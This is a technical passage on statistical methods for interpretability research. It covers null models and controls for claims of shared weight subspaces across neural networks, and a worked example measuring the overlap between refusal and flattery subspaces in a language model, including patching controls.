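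For Mistral, the researchers also varied how many adapters they used to find the subspace, and tested each subspace on nine other tasks. The original adapters scored 73.7 on a measure of agreement with reference answers. Reconstructions scored 55.8 with a subspace from 50 adapters, 66.1 with 150, 71.9 with 250 and 72.3 with 450, so a subspace from many tasks can represent new ones quite well. But 50 adapters of rank 16 already supply 800 vectors per layer, which should be plenty to locate a few strong directions. The large improvement beyond 50 adapters suggests that new tasks also depend on weaker directions.

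The paper compares these results with a curve for models with independent subspaces and with a "secondary subspace" made from the components just after the retained ones. Adapters reconstructed from those components performed much worse.

Neither reference distinguishes convergence from a common starting point. In December 2025, a commenter on Hacker News objected that the vision transformers were fine-tuned versions of the same base model, so the subspace was universal only to that model. The paper's list of models lends this some support, since many of the names include "vit-base-patch16-224", the name of a public model. The GPT-2 collection is also less diverse than its size suggests, because more than 100 of its 177 models belong to a single series published by one contributor.

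The leftover components are a weak control because, by definition, they hold less variance than the leading ones. Even if all 500 models were exact copies of one network, and so had not converged, the leading components would still reconstruct them better than the leftover ones. The comparison shows that the leading components matter for performance, but not why the models share them.

### How a common start can produce a shared subspace

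The average subtracted in step 1 affects how much of the shared pretrained weights remains. A fine-tuned weight matrix is the pretrained matrix W₀ plus a change ΔW. When the method compresses only one side of the matrix, it subtracts a single average row or column, which leaves most of W₀ in every model. If the changes account for 1% of the matrices' squared length, about 99% of the variance in the stack comes from 500 copies of W₀, and the "universal" components are essentially the principal components of the pretrained model.

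When the method compresses both sides of a matrix, it subtracts the average of the complete matrices. This removes W₀, but step 3 adds the average back. Every reconstructed model therefore begins as the average of hundreds of fine-tuned models and might perform well even if the retained components contributed little. The natural baseline is the average with no components added. The analysis excludes each model's first and last layers, so the baseline should also leave those layers unchanged.

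The Mistral adapters contain only changes, so W₀ can't explain their shared directions, but a shared random initialization could. LoRA writes each change as BA, and training conventionally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. If all the adapters used the same random seed, their A matrices began with the same 16 rows. If those rows then moved only a little during training, a stack of 8,000 rows from 500 adapters would lie close to about 16 directions, whatever the tasks. Kaushik and colleagues report that 16 or fewer directions hold most of the information. The match may be a coincidence, but this explanation is easy to test by comparing the trained A matrices with their starting values, or by seeing whether the B matrices show the same concentration.

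Because A and B are not unique, the researchers describe their result as structure in the stored adapters and suggest analysing ΔW directly as an alternative. This would also reduce, but not eliminate, the influence of the starting values, because the rows of BA are combinations of the rows of A.

### Nulls that separate convergence from inheritance

Several controls could distinguish these explanations. Each keeps a different part of what the models have in common.

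| Control | What it keeps | What a result above it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate each model's weights independently | Each matrix's singular values | The models share orientations, perhaps because of a common start |
| Rotate only each model's change from W₀ | The common start and the singular values of each change | The changes share orientations |
| Fine-tune the same base model on shuffled labels | The start, inputs, optimiser and random seeds | The sharing depends on learning real tasks |
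| Compare models from different starts | The architecture and the tasks | The sharing does not depend on one start |
| Use random bases of equal rank | The number of components | The components capture more than arbitrary ones would |

The first control replaces each weight matrix W with QWR, where Q and R are random rotations drawn separately for each model. This preserves the singular values exactly and makes the orientations independent across models, so it is an explicit version of the independent-subspaces reference. For 500 adapters of rank 16 in 4,096 dimensions, the 16 leading components of the rotated rows would hold about 1% of the variance if each adapter used its 16 directions equally, and at most about 6% if each used a single direction. Almost any common influence on the adapters would raise the share above these values, so this reference is easy to exceed.

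Rotating only the changes is stricter, but it still doesn't account for one reason unrelated tasks change similar directions. For a single training example, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of an error vector and the layer's input activation. The input directions of the change therefore lie in the span of the activations the layer received. When these activations are anisotropic, fine-tuning on almost any text will change overlapping directions. Fine-tuning on shuffled labels reproduces this effect because the inputs and the starting network stay the same.

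The most direct test of universality is to compare models fine-tuned from different starting points. Researchers could fine-tune two independently pretrained models of the same architecture on the same tasks. If the hypothesis is right, subspaces from different pretrained models should overlap nearly as much as those from the same pretrained model. However, separately trained transformers may differ in the order of their neurons and the rotation of their activations, so researchers would have to align the models first. Any alignment procedure searches for similarity and can create some by chance, so the control models need to go through the same procedure.

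Random bases of equal rank are the easiest control to run and usually the weakest. A random 16-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional space keeps about 2% of the squared length of a weight vector, so it is easy to beat. Random combinations of the pretrained model's leading components would be a stricter control. If these reconstructed unseen models as well as the universal components did, the pretrained model would explain the universal components' success.

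### Results from networks trained from scratch

The revised paper includes collections in which a shared pretrained model can't explain the shared directions. One has nine ResNet-50 image classifiers trained from random initialisations on mostly separate datasets, including photographs, faces, medical scans and house numbers. For each of five test models, Kaushik and colleagues computed components from the other eight and projected the test model onto them. The projected models' average accuracy was 56.69% with enough components to hold 60% of the variance, 77.91% with enough for 80%, and 80.85% with enough for 95%. The original models averaged 81.00%.

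This is limited evidence that independently trained networks share structure. A convolutional layer contains many small grids of weights, called kernels, each connecting one input channel to one output channel. The researchers flattened every kernel into a short vector and looked for components of these vectors. A 3 × 3 kernel has only nine numbers, so the shared subspace lies in a nine-dimensional space. In 36 of the 52 layers, each kernel is 1 × 1, a single number, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

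In the remaining 16 layers, the sharing exceeds what simple null models predict. The reported number of coefficients is equivalent to fewer than two per 3 × 3 kernel at the 80% threshold. A random subspace of that size would capture less than a fifth of the variance, and kernels from an untrained network with independent weights would need eight of the nine components to reach 80%. Training therefore gives the kernels common spatial patterns, even when the networks start from different weights and are trained on different images.

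A likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are usually similar, which favours smooth patterns and edge detectors. Researchers have long known that the first layers of such networks learn similar edge filters. The kernels also have a fixed orientation, since left, right, up and down mean the same thing in every network. Transformers have no comparable axes inside their layers, so success with ResNets is weak evidence that separately trained transformers would share a weight subspace. The components also don't determine how the channels connect. Each reconstructed ResNet keeps over two million coefficients of its own, and these could differ completely between networks.

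The same applies to the paper's 20 StyleGAN2 image generators, some of which were fine-tuned rather than trained from scratch. Their shared components also describe 3 × 3 kernels. Projection barely changed a standard image-quality score, but the reconstructed images differed from the originals by roughly 10% of the full brightness range.

A test on fully connected networks is more relevant to transformers because it uses whole weight matrices. Kaushik and colleagues trained 20 networks from scratch, each to generate a different 3D shape, and kept enough components to hold 95% of the variance. Reconstructing the networks from these components raised the average distance between the generated and true shapes from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models. What this result means depends on how many components the threshold required. If independently rotated copies of the networks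 needed nearly as many, the high threshold would explain the good reconstructions. If they needed far more, the networks would share directions that neither a common start nor their individual spectra could explain.

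## Working through one overlap claim from raw number to report

A researcher extracts a four-dimensional subspace for refusal and another for flattery from a language model whose residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. The subspaces overlap by 0.30. This example is invented, but a researcher with real data would face the same decisions in much the same order.

### The claim and the choices made in advance

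The claim "refusal and flattery share directions" is too vague to test. It could mean that the two subspaces have at least one direction in common, that they coincide, or that they overlap more than unrelated subspaces would. The researcher decides to test whether, at layer 16 and at the last token of the user's request, the two subspaces overlap more than random subspaces with the same covariance as the differences between matched prompts. This choice determines the statistic (the overlap score), the null model and the tail of the null distribution that counts as evidence. If the claim were about one common direction, the largest cosine would be the better statistic.

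Writing down thresholds before the experiment also helps, because it makes a failure clear. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf) required in advance that removing the persona subspace change the rate of the narrow behaviour taught by fine-tuning by no more than five percentage points. The rate fell by 90 points, so the result missed the limit.

Researchers should choose the layer with data that the test doesn't use. *SteerCheck* picks the layer where a concept's matched pairs agree best with each other, using only the pairs from which it builds the vector, and takes the lower layer in a tie. The choice of layer can change the conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson compared the effect of adding harmful content on refusal with the effect of removing it, in both Llama and OLMo. The models' scores for this asymmetry differed by 1.03 at layer 16 but by 0.26 at layer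 12, because Llama's decision was already fixed before layer 16.

The researcher also fixes k = 4 for both concepts, since scores for different k have different chance levels. Scores for neighbouring values of k are still worth reporting as a check. Sharma and colleagues varied a related setting by removing between one and four decision directions before measuring overlap. In Llama-3-8B, the average overlap stayed between 0.59 and 0.68, but its correlation with the effects of interventions fell from 0.54 to 0.02.

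### The same overlap under two nulls

The uniform null predicts an overlap of 4/4,096, or about 0.001, so the measured 0.30 is 307 times chance. This comparison tests only whether the subspaces are randomly oriented in the full space. The researcher's claim is narrower, so the null has to include the uneven spread of the difference vectors.

Suppose, for simplicity, that these vectors vary evenly in 20 dimensions and hardly at all in the rest. Random subspaces with the same covariance then have a mean overlap of 4/20, or 0.20, and the ratio of the observed overlap to the random mean drops from 307 to 1.5. The random overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.055 and a 95th percentile of about 0.296. If 439 of 9,999 random pairs reach the observed 0.30, the p-value is (1 + 439)/10,000, or 0.044, which is just under the usual 5% threshold.

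If the prompts share a format, a stricter null may be appropriate, such as the average overlap between unrelated concepts that use the same templates. If a dozen such concepts overlapped by 0.28 on average, most of the excess over 0.20 would probably come from the templates. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) uses a different second null. To test whether a model stores answers in two languages in the same subspace, it compares the overlap with random subspaces and with subspaces from independently trained models. The independent models have the same architecture and training method but not the anisotropy that both languages share within one model, so this comparison can't replace a covariance-matched null.

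The raw overlap is meaningful even without a null model. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* shows that removing one subspace from the basis vectors of another reduces their squared length by a share equal to the overlap. Removing the refusal subspace would therefore leave 70% of the squared length of the flattery axes. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) reports overlaps of about 0.19 to 0.34 between ten-dimensional subspaces for sentiment, depression and political stance, and calls them low. That is a fair description of how much removing one concept would take away from another, but it doesn't establish whether the covariance alone would produce as much overlap.

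### A positive control and a split-half ceiling

Before interpreting 0.30, the researcher checks that the test can detect known sharing. A second refusal dataset with different wording and requests is a suitable positive control. If its subspace overlaps with the original refusal subspace by, say, 0.60, the overlap exceeds the null's 95th percentile of 0.296 and the test can continue. If the control fails, a low overlap between refusal and flattery is not evidence that they don't share directions. One possible cause of failure is a saturated null, in which a massive activation aligns nearly all random draws.

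The split-half ceiling answers a different question: how high would the score be if the two concepts had exactly the same subspace and only sampling noise separated the estimates? The researcher computes it as follows:

1. Divide the refusal prompts at random into two halves. Matched pairs stay together, and so do prompts from the same document or template.
2. Extract a four-dimensional subspace from each half with the full pipeline.
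3. Compute the overlap between the two subspaces.
4. Repeat with many random divisions and average the results.
5. Do the same for flattery.

The divisions reuse the same prompts, so the spread of their overlaps is not a standard error for the ceiling. Resampling whole documents or templates and repeating the procedure gives a better estimate of the ceiling's uncertainty.

Suppose both concepts have a ceiling of 0.75. The chance-corrected overlap is then

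(0.30 − 0.20)/(0.75 − 0.20) = 0.18.

So the measured excess is about 18% of the largest excess that these data could have shown. A simple model explains why this ratio is useful. If sampling noise tilts each estimated subspace towards a random draw from the null, it pulls every overlap towards the null mean N by the same factor r:

measured overlap = N + r(true overlap − N).

For identical subspaces, the true overlap is 1, so the ceiling is N + r(1 − N). Dividing the measured overlap's excess over N by the ceiling's excess over N cancels r and leaves (true overlap − N)/(1 − N). In the example, this implies a true overlap of 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.80, or about 0.35. If the two concepts had different ceilings, the denominator would be the geometric mean of the ceilings' excesses over N instead of 0.55.

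The researcher measured the 0.30 overlap with all the prompts but estimated each subspace used for the ceiling from only half of them. Halving the sample doubles the variance of the noise, which tilts the estimated subspaces more (the formula for principal components appeared with the Marchenko–Pastur law). This extra tilt makes the ceiling too low and the ratio too high.

The cleanest remedy is to compute the refusal–flattery overlap from half samples too. One can also extrapolate the ceiling to the full sample with the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use for the same problem in test reliability. If the noise behaves as it does in a difference of means, the full-sample value is 2g/(1 + g), where g is the square root of r for the half samples. Here r = 0.55/0.80 = 0.69, so g rises from 0.83 to 0.91. The corrected ceiling is about 0.86, the ratio falls from 0.18 to 0.15, and the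 implied true overlap is about 0.32. The correction is only approximate for principal components, because a weak component may disappear in a smaller sample.

Bootstrap resampling, used to avoid the smaller samples, tends to give too high a ceiling because two bootstrap samples contain many of the same prompts and therefore the same noise. For a difference of means in high dimensions, two bootstrap estimates have a cosine of about 0.5, and so an overlap of about 0.25, even when the concept has no effect.

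The bootstrap overlaps that Sharma and colleagues reported as multiples of chance are close to this kind of ceiling. In the table, the same-category values come from the eighth layer from the output, and the different-category values are averages over the last 12 layers.

| Model | Same refusal category, re-estimated | Different refusal categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
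| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

Mistral's overlap of 0.332 is at least as high as the overlap from re-estimating a single category, so the categories may share nearly everything that these data can resolve, even though the number looks moderate. In Gemma, the gap between the columns suggests more real difference between categories. This comparison is rough because the layers differ, and a ceiling for each layer would settle it.

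### When the ceiling is close to the null

If the ceiling in the example were 0.25 instead of 0.75, the largest detectable excess would be 0.05. An observed overlap of 0.22 would give a ratio of 0.40, but lowering the ceiling by 0.02 would change it to 0.67. The researcher should report the three overlaps without the ratio and conclude that the data can't distinguish complete sharing from none. Nadaf reports a ratio only if the confidence interval of its denominator excludes zero, which is a good general rule.

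More prompts will raise the ceiling if sampling noise is keeping it low. A smaller k can help if the last components are mostly noise, though the researcher then has to recompute the null and treat the result as a new analysis. If the null is high because the activations have few effective dimensions, more prompts won't help, and measuring at another token position is a better option.

Before collecting more data, it helps to check whether a larger sample could narrow the interval enough. Reblitz-Richardson considered a larger experiment on Llama after getting erratic results for a ratio of two effects, with a 95% interval from −2.3 to 4.9. The saved data showed that no feasible sample would narrow it enough, because the model already refused nearly all the requests, which left little room for the effect in the denominator.

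An overlap between two concepts that exceeds both ceilings is also a warning sign. The most likely cause is noise shared by the concepts, for example from using the same set of neutral prompts for both.

### Planting a known overlap

The positive control shows that the test can detect strong sharing. To find the weakest sharing it can detect, the researcher plants overlaps of known size in the data. Let a₁, …, a₄ be an orthonormal basis of the refusal subspace and n₁, …, n₄ be orthonormal vectors perpendicular to it. The vectors

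bᵢ = t aᵢ + √(1 − t²) nᵢ

span a subspace whose four principal angles with the refusal subspace all have a cosine of t. The overlap is therefore t², and t = 0.63 plants an overlap of 0.40. The researcher should draw the nᵢ from the covariance-matched distribution, so that the planted subspaces lie where real ones do.

Next, the researcher replaces the part of each flattery difference vector that lies in the estimated flattery subspace with a vector that has the same coordinates along b₁, …, b₄, leaving the rest unchanged. The researcher then resamples the prompts and repeats the extraction to measure how often the test detects the planted overlap. Suppose it detects an overlap of 0.30 in 30% of runs, 0.35 in 80% and 0.40 in 99%. A non-significant result would have been good evidence against a true overlap of 0.40, but almost no evidence against one of 0.30.

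*SteerCheck* did something similar for steering vectors. It built four random vectors at each of several known cosines to the direction that most increases the behaviour score. A cosine level counted as detected if at least three of its four vectors exceeded the 95th percentile of all three null families. Only the highest level, 0.20, was detected. The real steering vector had a cosine of 0.154, so the test was too weak to detect a vector like it reliably.

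This limit depended on the null. Against isotropic vectors alone, a cosine between 0.05 and 0.07 was enough, even under a stricter threshold. The cosine must be larger to exceed the sign-randomised family, because many of that family's vectors still point largely along the real one. Power also rose with the number of draws, from 0.887 with 199 per family to 0.947 with 299, in a simulation that *SteerCheck* ran beforehand.

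### If the researcher had searched the layers

The p-value of 0.044 is valid because the researcher chose layer 16 in advance. If the researcher had measured all 32 layers and reported the best one, at least one layer would show an equally extreme result by chance about 76% of the time, assuming the layers were independent. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still far above 5%.

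To correct for the search over layers, the researcher compares the best real layer with the best layer in each null draw, as in comparisons between networks. For a covariance-matched null, the draws for different layers also need to be correlated in the same way as the layers. The researcher can do this by drawing one set of random weights for the inputs and applying it to the centred difference vectors of every layer. Here the correction would almost certainly make the marginal result non-significant.

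### Matching the null to the claim

| Claim | Main null | Second null | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two concepts share a subspace in one network | Covariance-matched subspaces | Unrelated concepts with the same templates | Quoting a multiple of the uniform null |
| Two concepts have the same direction | Shuffled dataset labels | Split-half estimates of each concept | Treating "above chance" as "identical" |
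| Two concepts have separate subspaces | The lower tail of the covariance-matched null | Split-half estimates of each concept | Taking noisy estimates for separation |
| A direction belongs to its labelled concept | Sign flips within matched pairs | Unrelated concepts from similar pairs | Ignoring how closely the null vectors resemble the real one |
| Two networks represent the same inputs alike | Shuffled input pairing, with the layer search repeated | Shuffling only within categories | Reporting the best layer uncorrected |
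| Fine-tuned models converge on a weight subspace | Each model's weight change, rotated separately | Fine-tuning on shuffled labels | Counting a common starting point as convergence |
| Training created the sharing | Reinitialised networks | Networks trained on shuffled or unrelated data | Testing only against random subspaces |

The second null tests explanations that the main one leaves open. To find out why word embeddings have such a low local dimension, and more neighbourhood overlap than covariance-matched data, Quigley retrained embeddings on shuffled text, which keeps word frequencies but destroys context. At most 13% of the dimension result remained, so the low dimension depends mostly on which words occur together. For one training method, though, the shuffled text reproduced 91% of the excess neighbourhood overlap, because a few words became neighbours of very many others. The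 original embeddings had few such words, so the null matched their overlap for a reason that doesn't apply to them, and Quigley leaves the source of their excess open.

### What to report

For the refusal and flattery subspaces, a complete report would contain:

- **The setting:** layer 16, the last token of the request, k = 4 for both concepts, d = 4,096, all chosen in advance.
- **The raw overlap:** 0.30, with the four individual cosines.
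- **The null:** a mean of 0.20 and a 95th percentile of 0.296. It keeps the covariance of the difference vectors but not their clusters, the wording of the prompts or any tie to a concept.
- **The ceiling:** 0.75 from half samples, or about 0.86 after correction for sample size.
- **The p-value:** 0.044, one-sided, from 9,999 draws, with no search over layers.
- **The power:** 80% for a true overlap of 0.35.

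The chance-corrected overlap of 0.15 can accompany these numbers but shouldn't replace them, since readers can't recover the raw overlap from it. Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating a negative result and its detection limit in the same sentence.

### From shared geometry to shared use

These numbers don't measure whether the model uses the shared directions when it refuses or flatters. A direction can vary with both concepts and have no effect on the output. Overlap is also symmetric, but effects may not be. Sharma and colleagues found that removing one category's subspace could strongly change refusals in another category, while removing the second category's subspace had little effect on refusals in the first. Across pairs of categories, the correlation between overlap and the size of the effect was 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B.

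Testing whether the model uses the shared directions requires an intervention. The researcher takes the best-aligned pairs of directions from the singular value decomposition of AᵀB, averages each pair to get a shared direction, and removes the shared directions from the activations on new prompts. If the model uses them for both behaviours, refusal and flattery should both change. Sharma and colleagues did this for deceptive and sexual requests in Llama-3-8B. Removing the shared direction changed the log-probability margin between refusing and complying by about 0.9 for both. But removing the rest of the sexual-content subspace changed the margin by about 2.7, so the shared direction was not the most influential part of that subspace.

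The effect must exceed that of several matched random subspaces. These should have the same dimension, layer and token position as the real subspace and carry a similar share of the activations' squared length, which uniformly random subspaces don't. One way to get them is to draw many subspaces from the activations' covariance and keep those whose share is close to the real subspace's. Nadaf used a single random subspace for the persona experiment and repeated only the fine-tuning, so we don't know how much the effect varies between random subspaces.

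Random-vector controls can overturn a result. In an earlier experiment, pushing Llama-3.1-8B along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. When Reblitz-Richardson repeated the test and added random vectors of the same length for comparison, the harmfulness direction reversed no decisions, while the 95th percentile of the reversal rate for random vectors was 61% at one strength and 83% at another. The random vectors reversed many decisions that had been nearly even, so the reversal rate did not specifically measure harmfulness.

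A random control may also be too easy to beat. In 23 pairs of similar requests to OLMo, Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other (patching). Copying the whole activation changed the refusal measure by 0.083. Copying only a three-dimensional moral subspace changed it by 0.028, and a random three-dimensional subspace by 0.0005. But copying a single harm direction changed it by 0.026, so beating the random subspace does not establish that refusal depends on moral content in general.

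### The dispute over subspace patching

Even a successful patch can mislead, because patching a subspace can produce the expected change in behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). This requires a disconnected direction, which differs between the two inputs but doesn't affect anything later in the network, and a dormant direction, which could change the output but has the same value for both inputs.

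Their toy network copies a number x through three hidden units with values x, 0 and x and output weights 0, 2 and 1, so normally only the third unit affects the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the diagonal between the first two units changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The second unit is 0 for both inputs, but the patch activates it because the first unit differs between them. The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for x = 5.

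Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2, in a task where the model must work out which of two people receives an object. They searched for the direction with the best patching effect and found one that succeeded by their measure in a feed-forward layer that contributes little to the task. They argue that such directions should be common in feed-forward layers, where many hidden directions have no effect on the layer's output, and less common in the residual stream. To check for this, they propose patching only the part of the direction that affects the layer's output. If most of the patching effect disappears, the original patch relied on a disconnected direction.

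Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as real facts about distributed representations. They also show that an obviously correct answer can fail the check. In the toy network, the third unit alone carries the signal, but the part of its direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

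This counterexample depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Scaling it to length one, as the usual patching formula does, gives the full 5. The misleading diagonal also passes the scaled check, because the network has only one output and therefore only one readable direction. The toy network shows that the check can fail, but not how often it fails in a real model.

The objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. Wu and colleagues point out that patches in the feed-forward layers changed the model's answer as intended in at most 4.2% of cases, although GPT-2 solves 91.6% of the original tasks. The large effects appeared in a measure based on the gap between the two names' scores, and that gap can shrink a lot without changing the answer. They interpret these results as a failure to find structure in those layers.

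Both sides accept that a patch can combine directions in this way. Random subspaces don't guard against it, because the problem comes from searching for the most effective direction. For refusal and flattery, the researcher should therefore patch the residual stream, report how often the model's answer changes as well as the shift in its scores, and run the same search in a component known not to matter. It also helps to check that the shared directions vary on ordinary prompts and to identify the later attention heads or feed-forward blocks that read them.
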